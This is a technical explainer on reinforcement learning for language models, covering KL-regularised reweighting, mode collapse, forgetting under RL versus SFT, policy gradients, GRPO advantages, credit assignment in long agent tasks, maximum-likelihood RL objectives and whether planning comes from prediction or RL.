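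Reweighting whole responses can change the probabilities of single tokens in ways that look quite unlike reweighting. Suppose a model begins a geometry problem with algebra 90% of the time and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. The other 10% of the time, it begins with a diagram and succeeds in 90% of those attempts. Successes from each route make up 9% of all attempts, so half of the successes begin with a diagram. A policy that reproduced only the successes would therefore begin with a diagram 50% of the time instead of 10%, because that first step more often leads to success many tokens later. Hwang and colleagues trained a network that supplies the same kind of information about later rewards.

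Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RL is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They reason that RL without the penalty makes models degenerate, while methods that minimise a divergence without using RL work well, so they attribute the success to the divergence. That was a reasonable interpretation of the results in 2022, when the typical goal was fluent and varied text. It is harder to maintain now that developers train reasoning models successfully without any penalty. The word "evidence" in the Bayesian account is also partly a metaphor, because developers choose the reward and $\beta$ rather than determine them from observations. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the account does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little guidance on choosing training settings.

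### When the penalty becomes small

Lowering $\beta$ makes reward count for more. In the three-response example, the optimum changes as follows:

| $\beta$ | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the distribution in the last row the filtered model, which is the starting model conditioned on its response being correct. It is the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, so in the ideal case even a tiny penalty preserves all the variety among correct responses.

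At exactly zero, this guarantee disappears. A policy that always writes B, one that always writes C, and any mixture of the two all earn a reward of 1, and the objective gives no reason to prefer any of them. The policy that training ends up with depends on the route it takes, and the route favours responses that are already common. If each response has its own raw score and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, the score of response $i$ rises at a rate of

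$$p_i\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the current average reward. At the start $\bar{R}$ is 0.30, so B's score rises at 0.175 and C's at 0.035. B pulls ahead although the two are equally good, and the lead feeds on itself. By the time the model is right 88% of the time, B is 17 times as likely as C instead of five, and C is no more likely than it was at the beginning. If training continues long enough, almost all the probability goes to B. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse to the same source, the expected-reward objective, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

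A reward model gives graded scores, so responses seldom tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that, without a penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward reflects human preferences perfectly. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which maximising reward made the output less fluent or less varied.

A small penalty gives less protection in practice than the table suggests. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that this direction of KL divergence penalizes a model for writing things to which the starting model gave low probability, but not for leaving out valid alternatives. In the example, always writing B has a divergence of 1.39, against 1.20 for the filtered model, which also keeps C. At $\beta = 0.05$, that difference amounts to less than 0.01 of reward. A network that made slightly fewer errors writing only B than writing the mixture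 would therefore do better by dropping C.

Dymetman thinks that real networks are often in this position, because memorising one correct response is easy and reproducing the right proportions of all of them is hard. A toy experiment illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, which count as correct if the last symbol matches the first. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The trained model could look back only one symbol, so it could not represent the filtered model. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the other six correct sequences, which the trained model rarely produced. A model that could look back at both earlier symbols could represent the filtered model, but it also collapsed when $\beta$ was small, because its first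 training steps led it towards a single answer. Starting from a solution found with a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem.

Even the ideal optimum may not be very diverse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the target distribution tends to be concentrated. This is compatible with B and C keeping their ratio, because the probabilities of two correct responses can easily differ by a factor of thousands, and a target that preserves that ratio leaves the rarer response just as rare relative to the common one.

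In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) saw the ideal behaviour in a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of actions, where RL with any positive $\beta$ kept both groups. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, again with a KL penalty, to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. In practice, this model explored relatively few kinds of route after RL, and adding an explicit reward for variety increased the number significantly.

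### RL's Razor

RL often stays near the starting model even without a penalty for moving away from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with SFT on four new tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For the language model, they used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The reward was pass or fail, and there was no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared accuracy on the new task with accuracy on older abilities. For the language model, they measured older abilities with six benchmarks covering areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming.

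RL improved the new skill while scores on older abilities barely changed. SFT could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but only by losing older abilities, with the largest losses in the mathematics experiment. RL also changed the model's internal representations less. On a measure of how similarly two networks represent random Wikipedia paragraphs, where 1 means identical, the RL model scored 0.94 against its starting model and the SFT model scored 0.56.

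Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. They tested this most thoroughly on a small image classifier, which had to answer with any even digit when shown an even number and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so many different policies could be perfect. A single curve relating forgetting to divergence explained 96% of the variation across the classifier's RL and SFT runs, compared with 71% for the language models. The size of the weight change was a much poorer predictor.

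Two differences between RL and SFT might explain the smaller divergence. RL trains on the model's own current responses (on-policy training), and it lowers the probability of wrong responses as well as raising that of right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two separately by comparing four algorithms on the science questions. An on-policy method that learned only from correct responses behaved like GRPO, while a method that used wrong responses but took all its text from other models behaved like SFT. The source of the text therefore mattered more than the negative examples. A model that learns from its own samples can only shift probability among things it already writes fairly often, as the reweighting view holds.

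The comparison put SFT at somewhat of a disadvantage. Its mathematics examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and its science examples from GPT-4o, so the model had to learn another model's way of writing along with the skill. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the image classifier the correct labels closest to its existing predictions, SFT forgot even less than RL did.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed the main result on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also ran GRPO with $\beta$ at 0.05 and at 0, and the balance between learning and forgetting was about the same in most cases, so the penalty did not explain why the models kept their older abilities. One of their comparisons is hard to reconcile with a simple version of RL's Razor. They had the starting model answer the training questions, kept only the correct answers, and used these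 for SFT. Such answers are samples from the filtered model, which is as close to the starting model as an always-correct policy can be. Yet SFT on them caused more forgetting than RL for a similar gain, probably because repeated training on a fixed set of samples takes a network past the distribution they came from. Generating new samples at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially.

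Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest always-correct policy that the network can represent. The proof assumes that each round of training fits the reweighted distribution almost exactly before the model samples again. In the example, one such round would take B and C straight to 0.83 and 0.17, keeping B's lead at about five. Ordinary training takes many small, partial steps and can end somewhere else, as in the calculation where B's lead grew to 17. They also caution that neural networks do not satisfy all the conditions of the proof.

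A model can also keep its unrelated abilities while forgetting how to solve some problems in the task it is training on. In GRPO, a group of responses that are all correct or all wrong provides no learning signal, because no response's reward differs from the group's average. The problems a model learns from therefore change as it improves, and it can forget how to solve ones it had mastered. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated this effect by collecting successful responses from RL runs without a KL penalty and using them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics finished with accuracy averaging 7.9 percentage points below each problem's earlier best when the data was in order, and 3.6 points below when it was shuffled. For a Llama model trained on programming, the losses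 were 12.4 and 4.3 points. Mixing old successes back into actual RL runs reduced the forgetting, which suggests that the order matters there too.

### How much reweighting can change

The formula for $p^*$ describes the model that training would produce at convergence, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train that long, which is one reason models stay near their starting points. Many recent RLVR recipes also drop the penalty. According to Dymetman, their designers consider it too conservative for long chains of thought, and *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which removing it improved results. Without the penalty, the formula does not determine which model training would converge to. The case for reweighting then depends on findings such as RL's Razor, which come from models of at most 8 billion parameters and from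 training runs far smaller than the one behind Reflection's Beam. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their result holds for the largest models.

Real runs can also fall short of the formula by failing to reinforce correct responses. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon* examines problems that a model fails to learn through RL even though it sometimes solves them. The paper concludes that the low starting probability of the correct responses does not fully account for these failures. Low probability was a possible explanation because the KL penalty, or the limit that training algorithms place on each update, could suppress what the model learns from very improbable responses.

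Where the formula applies, it allows very large changes. Suppose a starting model solves a problem once in a million attempts. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier for a correct response is about 22,000, and the optimal model solves the problem 2% of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, the multiplier is about 485 million, and the optimal model solves it 99.8% of the time. This is pure reweighting, because correct responses keep their probabilities relative to one another, but at $\beta = 0.05$ a user would see the model go from almost never solving the problem to almost always solving it.

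A training run would have trouble reaching that result. With 1,000 rollouts on that problem, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 0.1%, and without a success there is no correct response to reinforce. The formula compares all possible responses at once and ignores the need to find them by sampling. It also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on easier problems can therefore make successes on a harder one common enough to find.

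The claim that RL only reweights what a model already writes depends on what counts as already writing it. A softmax gives every token some probability, so almost no response has probability zero in practice, although *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. If any positive probability is enough, the claim is true of every model and therefore uninformative. Even an untrained network gives any particular proof a tiny probability, so if RL somehow taught it the proof, that would still count as reweighting. Limiting the number of attempts makes the claim testable. For instance, researchers can use pass@k to test the claim that RL rarely teaches a model to solve problems its starting model could not solve in a thousand tries.

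## The view that reinforcement learning trains a model to reach outcomes

Another view focuses on what RL trains a model to do, whereas the reweighting view concerns how far RL moves the model from its starting point. Pre-training trains a model to match a body of text, including its mistakes, and RL trains it to achieve a result. People who hold this view consider that a change in kind, because a model could match human writing perfectly and still fail wherever the writers failed.

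Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the best-known case for this view. They argue that an agent trained to imitate people can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably cannot surpass people in fields such as mathematics and science, because human data does not contain discoveries that people have yet to make. Such an agent also learns the errors of its time. If it had been trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical problems by spirits living in things. People got past such ideas by testing them, and Silver and Sutton think that agents must do the same. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system, and became the first program to reach medal standard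 at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action, such as a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material. RLHF doesn't meet this standard because people judge a response before anyone has acted on it. A model therefore gets no credit for a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Unit tests are closer to grounded rewards than a rater's opinion, although somebody still has to write the tests.

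### Matching a distribution and maximising a score

Suppose that 70% of the written answers to a question repeat a misconception and the other 30% are correct. Let $q$ be the probability that a model gives the misconception. Next-token prediction maximises the average log-probability of the written answers:

$$0.7 \log q + 0.3 \log(1 - q)$$

This is highest at $q = 0.7$. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the misconception earns 0, the expected reward is $1 - q$, which is highest at $q = 0$.

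| Probability of the misconception | Average log-probability of the text | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.76 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | −0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | −0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | −3.23 | 0.99 |

If 70% of the text on a question repeats a misconception, the best predictor of that text repeats it 70% of the time, whereas the best policy never repeats it. A model that is right 99% of the time predicts this text poorly, because it gives the misconception a probability of only 0.01.

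Lowering the temperature would make the misconception more common. At temperature 0.5 it rises to 84% of answers, and greedy decoding produces it every time. Here RL raises the probability of the correct answer, while a low temperature reduces it. Both would raise it if the correct answer were also the most popular one.

The 70% figure is for a prompt that gives no hint about who is writing. After three pages of a careful textbook, a good predictor would give the misconception a much lower probability. The result also depends on the reward. Suppose the reward comes from raters, 70% of whom believe the misconception, and each rater approves only of answers they agree with. Always giving the misconception then earns an average reward of 0.7, while always giving the correct answer earns 0.3, so RL would train the model toward repeating the misconception every time.

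This is consistent with the reweighting view, because raising the probability of the correct answer from 30% before RL to 100% is reweighting. But RL changes the kind of target the model is trained on, since it rewards correct answers. Once a next-token predictor matches the distribution of its training text, being right more often does not improve its training loss.

### The policy gradient

To raise the expected reward, a training program needs to know how it changes when the weights change slightly. The reward may come from a compiler or a proof checker, and calculus cannot pass through those. The derivation that Lambert gives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* avoids the problem by differentiating only the model's own probabilities. For a single prompt, the expected reward and its gradient are

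$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,R(y), \qquad \nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y)$$

The sum covers every possible response, far too many to list. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, so $p\,\nabla \log p$ can replace $\nabla p$:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

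This is now an average over responses that the model itself writes, and a program can estimate it by sampling a few of them. Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(y) \sum_t \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big]$$

For an agent, the text contains search results, error messages and other tool output as well as the tokens the model writes. Once the model has sent a query, the probability of getting a particular search result does not depend on the model's weights, so the gradient of that probability is zero and its term drops out of the sum in the policy gradient. The model therefore learns to act on search results without learning to predict them.

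In next-token prediction, the gradient is $\sum_t \nabla \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. It has the same form as the reinforcement learning gradient, except that the text comes from a document and every token has a weight of 1. That is why Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, say that most RL on language models looks like supervised learning on outputs the model generates.

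With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula reinforces correct responses and ignores wrong ones. It is also noisy, because a handful of samples may contain several successes or none. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline $b$, a number such as the average reward, so that they reinforce only what did better than expected. This leaves the average gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

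The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. After the subtraction, a wrong response has a negative weight, and the update makes it less likely.

### One step of GRPO

GRPO, the algorithm in many of the experiments on reweighting, takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. Suppose a program samples eight responses to a geometry problem, and a checker finds two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so subtracting it leaves 0.75 for each correct response and −0.25 for each wrong one. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.433:

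$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The result, called the advantage, is 1.73 for a correct response and −0.58 for a wrong one. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a response. This pushes up the probability of every token in a correct response, including those in a needless detour, and pushes down the probability of every token in a wrong response, including those in a good first paragraph.

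The pushes partly cancel when they are added up. All eight responses start from the same prompt, so they affect the same distribution for the first token. Suppose that both correct responses and one wrong one begin with a diagram, while the other five wrong ones begin with algebra. The pushes on the diagram opening add up to 1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58 ≈ 2.89, and those on the algebra opening add up to −2.89. The diagram opening becomes more likely, even though one response that used it was wrong. If all eight responses had begun with the same word, the pushes on that word would have cancelled exactly.

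An optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction of the combined gradient. Programs often reuse a batch of responses for several such adjustments, and a limit taken from PPO removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value at sampling time. The updated model then writes new responses, and the procedure repeats. The eight scores are the only information about quality in this step, and they don't show what a correct solution looks like.

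### Credit in a long task

A single score has to cover much more text when the model works as an agent. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts an answer to an easy mathematics problem at about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from a hard competition. Agents commonly take 10 to 100 turns or more, and in one software-repair set-up they averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Working out which of these tokens raised or lowered the score is called credit assignment.

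The RL objective extends beyond the next token, which is also clearest in long tasks. In pre-training the text is fixed, so the loss never favours a token because it would make later success more likely. In RL, the model continues from the token it sampled, and the final reward applies to that token too. RL for language models typically uses no discounting, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 3*, so a reward at the end counts as much for the first token as for the last.

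RL can make an agent more likely to start a repair by writing a test that reproduces the bug, even though the test doesn't fix anything. Silver and Sutton likewise describe agents whose individual steps may bring no benefit, or even do harm in the short term, but contribute to later success. The objective usually covers only what happens before the rollout ends, so a repair that passes the tests but causes trouble a month later still receives full reward. The objective also describes only the training, and whether the trained model itself pursues reward is a separate question.

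Giving every token the same advantage wastes much of the signal. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins a task, and dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. Averaging over many rollouts corrects this, but the number needed depends on how much the action matters. If an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, about nine rollouts with it and nine without are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. If it raises the chance only from 50% to 52%, about 5,000 of each are needed. At 131,000 tokens per attempt, as in the software repairs, those 10,000 attempts would use about 1.3 billion tokens.

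PPO uses a more precise method, which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate at each token how much reward the attempt will go on to earn. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change in that estimate. If the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.1 at the wrong tool call, the call gets an advantage of −0.5, and later steps that leave the estimate at 0.1 get an advantage close to zero. But the critic is usually another large language model, and *GraphHCA* (2026) cites the resources needed to train one as a reason to look for alternatives.

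One alternative is to compare individual steps across rollouts. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this assigns credit more finely than a single score for the whole attempt, but the estimates are noisier. Its method combines the two for each decision, giving more weight to the step-level comparison where the model assigned its response a low probability.

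*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had the agent help assign credit to its own turns. When its context filled up, the agent wrote a summary and cited the earlier turns that had supplied important evidence. Because an agent might learn to cite everything, the training program checked the citations against the other rollouts in the group, treating two searches as the same action if they retrieved largely the same documents. A cited turn got extra credit if at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cited it. It got no extra credit if both successful and failed rollouts cited it, and it could get a larger penalty if at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones cited it.

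On BrowseComp-Plus, a test that requires many searches to answer one question, this method raised accuracy over the untrained agents by 37.0 percentage points for the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and 36.2 points for the one with 32 billion. The strongest competing RL method scored 8.5 and 5.6 points lower. There were only 83 test questions, so the 8.5-point gap amounts to about seven questions. Methods with cruder credit assignment also achieved most of the gain over the untrained agents.

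Better statistics cannot always show which action caused a result. Zhang proves that if something outside a log of text, actions and rewards affected the result, the log may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent restarts a server and the task succeeds. If the log does not show what state the server was in, we can't tell whether the restart saved the task or put it at risk. To find out, researchers would have to restore the exact state before the restart, try something else, and run both versions to the end. They can do that in a sandbox they control, but rarely on a live website.

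### Why reinforcement learning needs a good starting model

Even with perfect credit assignment, RL learns slowly from rare successes. Let $p$ be the probability of the only correct response to a prompt, and let $z$ be its raw score relative to all the alternatives, so that $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Raising $z$ a little changes the expected reward and the log-likelihood of the correct response at these rates:

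$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1 - p$$

At $p = 0.01$ the first is 0.0099 and the second is 0.99, a hundred times as large. The first has an extra factor of $p$ because RL has to sample the correct response before it can reinforce it, whereas in supervised fine-tuning someone supplies the response.

The difference compounds because a response is hard to find while it is rare. The last two columns of this table show how long, in the same arbitrary units, an idealised training run would take to raise the response's probability to 50% if it followed each slope exactly.

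| Starting probability | Slope for expected reward | Slope for log-likelihood | Time with expected reward | Time with log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | about 10,000 | 10.2 |

Sampling makes this problem worse in real runs. At $p = 0.01$, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no success, and GRPO learns nothing from them.

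Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is small whenever the rewards of the model's responses vary little, however poor those rewards are. A model that always writes equally mediocre answers is therefore stuck in the same way as one that always fails. On three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, many prompts had this problem with the starting models, GPT-2 and a small T5, and RL barely improved the models. Raising the learning rate or the temperature did not solve the problem. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before RL worked much better. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for RL to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

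Those models are tiny by current standards, but the slope is the same for any model that uses a softmax. This slope explains why developers put so much work into pre-training, SFT and mid-training before RL starts. Davis and Recht write that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no refinement of the policy gradient will make progress.

### How the two objectives connect

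GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these slopes. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is now the total probability of all correct responses. This is small when $p$ is near 0, so dividing by it gives hard problems more weight than they have under plain expected reward. Davis and Recht show that such divisions, which algorithm designers usually justify as a way to reduce noise, also change what the algorithm maximises.

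They write the objective as the average over prompts of $h(p)$, where $h$ is some function that rises with $p$. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, has $h(p) = p$. Under idealised assumptions, GRPO has $h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Rejection sampling, which discards wrong responses and trains on the correct ones, comes close to $h(p) = \log p$. The slope of $h$ is the weight that a problem gets in training:

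| Algorithm | Objective | Weight at $p = 0.01$ | Weight at $p = 0.5$ | Weight at $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1 |

The weight of 100 cancels the factor of 0.01 that slowed training on expected reward. GRPO partly cancels that factor, but it also puts a large weight on problems that the model already solves almost every time.

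Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, make the link to maximum likelihood explicit. The logarithm of the success probability has a standard expansion:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. Taking gradients gives

$$\nabla \log p = \nabla\,\text{pass@}1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\,\text{pass@}2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\nabla\,\text{pass@}3 + \cdots$$

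Standard RL optimises a first-order approximation of the log-likelihood of success. The higher-order terms it omits matter most when successes are rare.

Their algorithm, MaxRL, restores as many of these terms as the number of rollouts allows. The only change to the code is to divide by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. In the geometry example, the two correct responses would get an advantage of 3 and the six wrong ones −1. For a problem with a success rate of 1%, 16 rollouts give a weight of about 15, and 128 rollouts give about 72. More rollouts therefore change the objective, whereas in ordinary RL they only reduce the noise.

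Tajwar and colleagues first tested this on sorting ImageNet photographs into categories, a task where they could also compute the exact likelihood. REINFORCE made hardly any progress from a low initial success rate, even with many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed ordinary supervised training. The researchers then trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@k was also higher than that of both the base model and the GRPO version.

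Pre-training and standard RL have different goals, even though these results make standard RL look like an imperfect form of maximum likelihood. In pre-training, "likelihood" is the probability of the text that people wrote, whereas here it is the total probability of all correct responses, whether or not anyone wrote them. In the misconception example, the best model under $\log p$ still never repeats the misconception. Davis and Recht point out that all these functions have the same optimum, which is to put all the probability on correct answers, provided the network can represent that. The logarithm changes how much weight each prompt gets during training. Training changes from matching to maximising because a test of success replaces people's text.

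Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm is the right choice. Tajwar and colleagues call maximum likelihood the principled objective and RL a workaround for being unable to differentiate through sampled text. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any function to plain $p$, and note that $\log p$ is not an ordinary likelihood when several answers count as correct. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) includes both objectives in one family by weighting each problem by $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 0$ is standard RL and $\gamma = 1$ is maximum likelihood. Zheng shows mathematically that the best $\gamma$ depends on the measure of success and on the noise in the estimates, since a large weight on a rare success also amplifies the noise from that one sample. These objectives share an optimum, but a run can stop long before reaching it, so the choice between them can still matter a great deal,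 as the ImageNet experiment shows.

### Short and long solutions to the parity problem

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where a model learns everything it needs from next-token prediction but still gives poor answers. The task is to find the parity of a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, by multiplying them all together. The answer is −1 if the list contains an odd number of −1s. Parity is hard to learn from answers alone because even someone who knows 49 numbers in a list of 50 can only guess the answer. It is easy to learn step by step because each step only multiplies the result so far by one more number.

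Researchers trained small transformers from scratch on a mixture of long solutions, which write out every intermediate product, and short ones, which give only the answer. With lists of 50 numbers and 75% long solutions, the model soon answered perfectly after training on next-token prediction. With 25% long solutions, it was still no better than a coin flip under greedy decoding after more than ten million examples.

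The model had learned the long method. At temperature 1, it wrote a long, correct solution 25% of the time and a short guess 75% of the time, the same mixture as in its training data. Half of the guesses were right by luck, so its accuracy was 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%. This is like the misconception example, with guessing in place of the misconception.

Greedy decoding did worse because long and short solutions can begin with the same token. A long solution starts by copying the first number in the list, and half of the short guesses are that same number. That number is therefore the most likely first token, with a probability of 0.25 (from long solutions) + 0.375 (from short guesses) = 0.625. The model then has a 0.25/0.625, or 40%, probability of continuing with a long solution and a 60% probability of stopping, so greedy decoding stops and leaves a guess as the answer. Continuing becomes more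 likely than stopping only when long solutions make up more than a third of the data, and the transformers began to succeed at about that threshold.

RL breaks the deadlock because long solutions are always correct and guesses are correct only half the time. Suppose the model writes many solutions and then trains only on the correct ones. Long solutions are 25% of everything it writes but 0.25/0.625, or 40%, of what is correct. If the model reproduces that mixture, 40% of its next batch is long. If $s$ is the share of long solutions, each round turns it into

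$$s_{\text{new}} = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

The odds of a long solution double each round, so its share rises from 25% to 40%, 57%, 73% and 84%, passing the threshold of one third after the first round. Starting from 1%, it would take six rounds to pass the threshold. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified model built from linear predictors. In the transformers, GRPO and two other RL algorithms raised greedy accuracy from chance to 100% with a tiny fraction of the examples used in pre-training, although one of the three algorithms became unstable in some settings. Responses grew from one step to fifty because longer answers were correct more often, even though the reward did not include length.

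The experiment supports both the outcome view and the reweighting view. Only a reward for correctness favored moving away from the 25% mixture, because that mixture was already the best prediction of the data that the model could efficiently learn. RL moved the model away from it by making long solutions more frequent, and the model already wrote those a quarter of the time. The set-up guarantees this, because the data contains correct long solutions from the start. The researchers consider that assumption reasonable for text from the internet. Next-token prediction also succeeded without RL when the data contained a larger share of long solutions.

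RL also needed a good enough starting model. If it began too early in pre-training, responses could get longer without becoming correct. In a version with multiplication, where the long solutions used the schoolbook method, RL took models from almost no correct greedy answers to high accuracy in many settings. In the hardest setting, with seven-digit numbers and 10% long solutions, the model never learned the long method during pre-training, and RL failed too.

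Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 3B, a pre-trained language model. They fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, with the reasoning removed from 95% of the examples. GRPO quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with all the reasoning left in, mostly by making it write out its reasoning every time. The model then kept improving, and its responses grew quite different from the examples. The researchers think RL was drawing on what the model had learned in pre-training during this later phase.

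## Does planning ahead come from prediction or from reinforcement learning?

An agent that writes a test before it repairs a bug seems to be planning. RL is a plausible source of this behavior because it rewards early steps that lead to later success. The model may also have learned to look ahead before RL began, because predicting text well can require some idea of what comes later. To tell which kind of training is responsible, researchers first need a definition of planning that they can test inside a network.

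### A testable definition

Good writing is weak evidence of planning, because a model might improvise it one word at a time. Even if researchers can predict later words from the network's internal activity, that isn't enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

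Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two causal conditions for planning. First, the model must represent a later word or idea, and this representation must cause the model to write it. They call this forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. They call this backward planning. For example, a model that plans to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" should write "an" first, and erasing its representation of "accountant" should make "an" less likely. A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may also represent Austin before it writes "is", but it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this is not backward planning.

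In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning implicit when the plan exists only in the network's hidden activity, and explicit when the model writes it out, as in a chain of thought. A written plan can also follow a hidden one. For example, when a prompt biases a model towards a wrong answer, the model often writes a chain of thought that justifies that answer. Maar and colleagues count this as implicit planning, because the answer must have influenced the reasoning before the model wrote either.

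### Why predicting the next token can require looking ahead

As with the two-word weather notes, the correct probability for the next token is a sum over everything that might follow it. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is a candidate token, then

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{e} P(a, e \mid s)$$

where the sum covers every possible ending $e$. Suppose people complete the sentence about financial records with "an accountant" 60% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 30% and "a clerk" 10%. The correct probability is then 0.60 for "an" and 0.40 for "a". A model that ignored the nouns and relied on how common the two articles are in English might give "a" 0.80 and "an" 0.20. Its average loss on that word would be 1.05, compared with 0.67 for the correct probabilities. Next-token training therefore rewards a model for working out the likely noun before it writes the article.

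Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, make the argument general. An energy-based model gives one score $R$ to a whole response and makes the response's probability proportional to $e^R$. Blondel and colleagues prove that each such model has an exact equivalent that works token by token. If the whole score comes at the end of the response, the equivalent model's raw score for the next token is

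$$q(s, a) = \log \sum_{e} e^{R(s, a, e)}$$

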